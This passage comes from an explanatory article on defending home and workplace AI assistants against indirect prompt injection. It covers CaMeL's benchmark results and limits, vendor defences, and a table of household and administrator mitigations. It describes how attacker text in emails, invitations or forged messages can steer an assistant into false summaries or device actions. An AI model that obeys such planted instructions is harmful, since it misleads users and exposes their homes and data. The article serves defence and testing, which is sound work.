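The CaMeL team tested the design on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of tasks for assistants that use tools. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The defence therefore lowered the completion rate by seven percentage points, equivalent to losing about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended system could do.

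That is a small drawback for protection that does not depend on predicting what attackers will do. But the guarantee covers only what the rules cover, and someone has to write them. Rules that are too loose may let a harmful call through, while overly strict ones will make the interpreter keep asking the user for permission, which brings back habituation.

Some requests do not suit the design at all. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planning model cannot write the full program before anyone has read the email. The assistant could refuse, or it could work out the steps and then ask the user to approve them.

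CaMeL also does not ensure that an answer is true. The reading model still processes the attacker's text, so it may write a false summary, for example that a meeting has moved to four o'clock, or that a manager wants some documents uploaded to a particular folder, as in SafeBreach's forged WhatsApp message. The assistant makes no forbidden call in either case, but harm occurs when the user believes the summary and misses the meeting or uploads the documents.

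An abusive event title could also reach the user, since the program is meant to display titles. The labels can help a little by letting the assistant show which parts of an answer are based on a stranger's text, though this is easier on a screen than through a speaker.

### Which products use such designs

By 2026, vendors had adopted parts of this approach. Gavish's April post lists "tool chaining policies" among the defences for Gemini in Workspace. These are rules, enforced by ordinary software, about which tool calls may follow others. Such a rule could stop Gemini from calling Google Home after it has read an invitation. Gavish does not give the rules, and does not describe a plan fixed in advance or labels on individual values.

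Nassi and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2025. One of their five defences prevents the assistant from launching other agents after it has read outside data, and another limits it to one agent at a time. The other three isolate agents from each other, check input and output, and compare results with and without outside data. The team did not build this combination of defences.

According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's FIDES system uses information flow control, the general method behind CaMeL's labels, to prevent indirect injection in agents. This does not mean that Microsoft 365 Copilot uses FIDES, and the flaws Cato reported in Copilot in December 2026 are a reason not to assume it does.

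Anthropic's strongest protection for its browser products, called auto mode, also blocks dangerous tool calls. But a classifier judges them, so it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not. OpenAI's guide for companies is closer in principle to CaMeL. It tells them to keep untrusted text from authorising any important action by itself, and calls instructions to the model "a weak defense" when used alone.

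None of these accounts describes a home assistant built on the full CaMeL design, so a household cannot simply buy one. It has to get some of the same protection by limiting what its current assistant is allowed to read and do.

### What a household can change

Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off every agent they do not need. They also think users should not have to be the main defence, because most are not security experts and may not understand what they have permitted. The settings below are worth using until vendors provide better protection, but each takes away something people bought the assistant for.

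| Change | What it helps prevent | What the household gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Add invitations only from known senders, or only after a reply | A stranger's text reaching the calendar unasked | Automatic entry of some genuine appointments |
| Disconnect Gemini's Utilities | Attacks through notifications, and the opening of other apps | Hearing and answering messages hands-free |
| Keep windows, garage doors and indoor cameras out of the assistant | Break-ins and spying through planted text | Voice control of those devices |
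| Use one agent for mail and another for the home | An email changing the heating | Requests that combine the two, such as warming the house before the last meeting ends |
| Leave permission requests switched on | Unattended actions by an outside agent | Speed |
| Delete memories and scheduled tasks nobody recognises | Attacks that survive the original conversation | A few minutes now and then |

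A household that wants to make only one change should probably disconnect the assistant from devices that open the home. Few people need to operate a ground-floor window by voice, and disconnecting it prevents attackers from opening it through the assistant, whichever channel they use. Someone with limited mobility may prefer to keep the window connected and disconnect the mail and calendar instead.

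Changing the calendar setting is the easiest defence but covers the least. Using separate agents for mail and home devices is more thorough, but text may still pass between them if they share an account, a memory or a conversation.

### What an administrator can change

A company's administrator can do more, because many settings, including the calendar setting and the choice of data sources, apply to every employee at once. Connecting fewer sources leaves less to steal, though employees may then have to look for old correspondence themselves.

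For assistants that can also take actions, OpenAI's guide advises companies to require separate approval for sensitive steps and to enforce permissions in the system that carries out those steps. A payment system should refuse an unauthorised payment even if the agent treats the payment as part of its task. The guide also recommends keeping records that link each action to the agent, the task and the person who requested it. These records help investigators trace a leak, but the company then has to store and protect detailed logs of its employees' work.

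Approval before sending is not enough by itself. In another of the guide's examples, an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, and a person checks each reply before it goes out. The agent might still disclose the records by another route that nobody checks, so the administrator should also limit which records it can open. The drafts will then be less complete, and staff will have to add the missing details.

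Administrators can also test their own setup by putting harmless instructions in a document that the assistant will read. The guide recommends following the test through to the affected system, to confirm that a limit there stops the action. A refusal by the model is less reassuring, because a different wording might succeed. These tests take staff time, and the company has to repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model or someone adds a connector.
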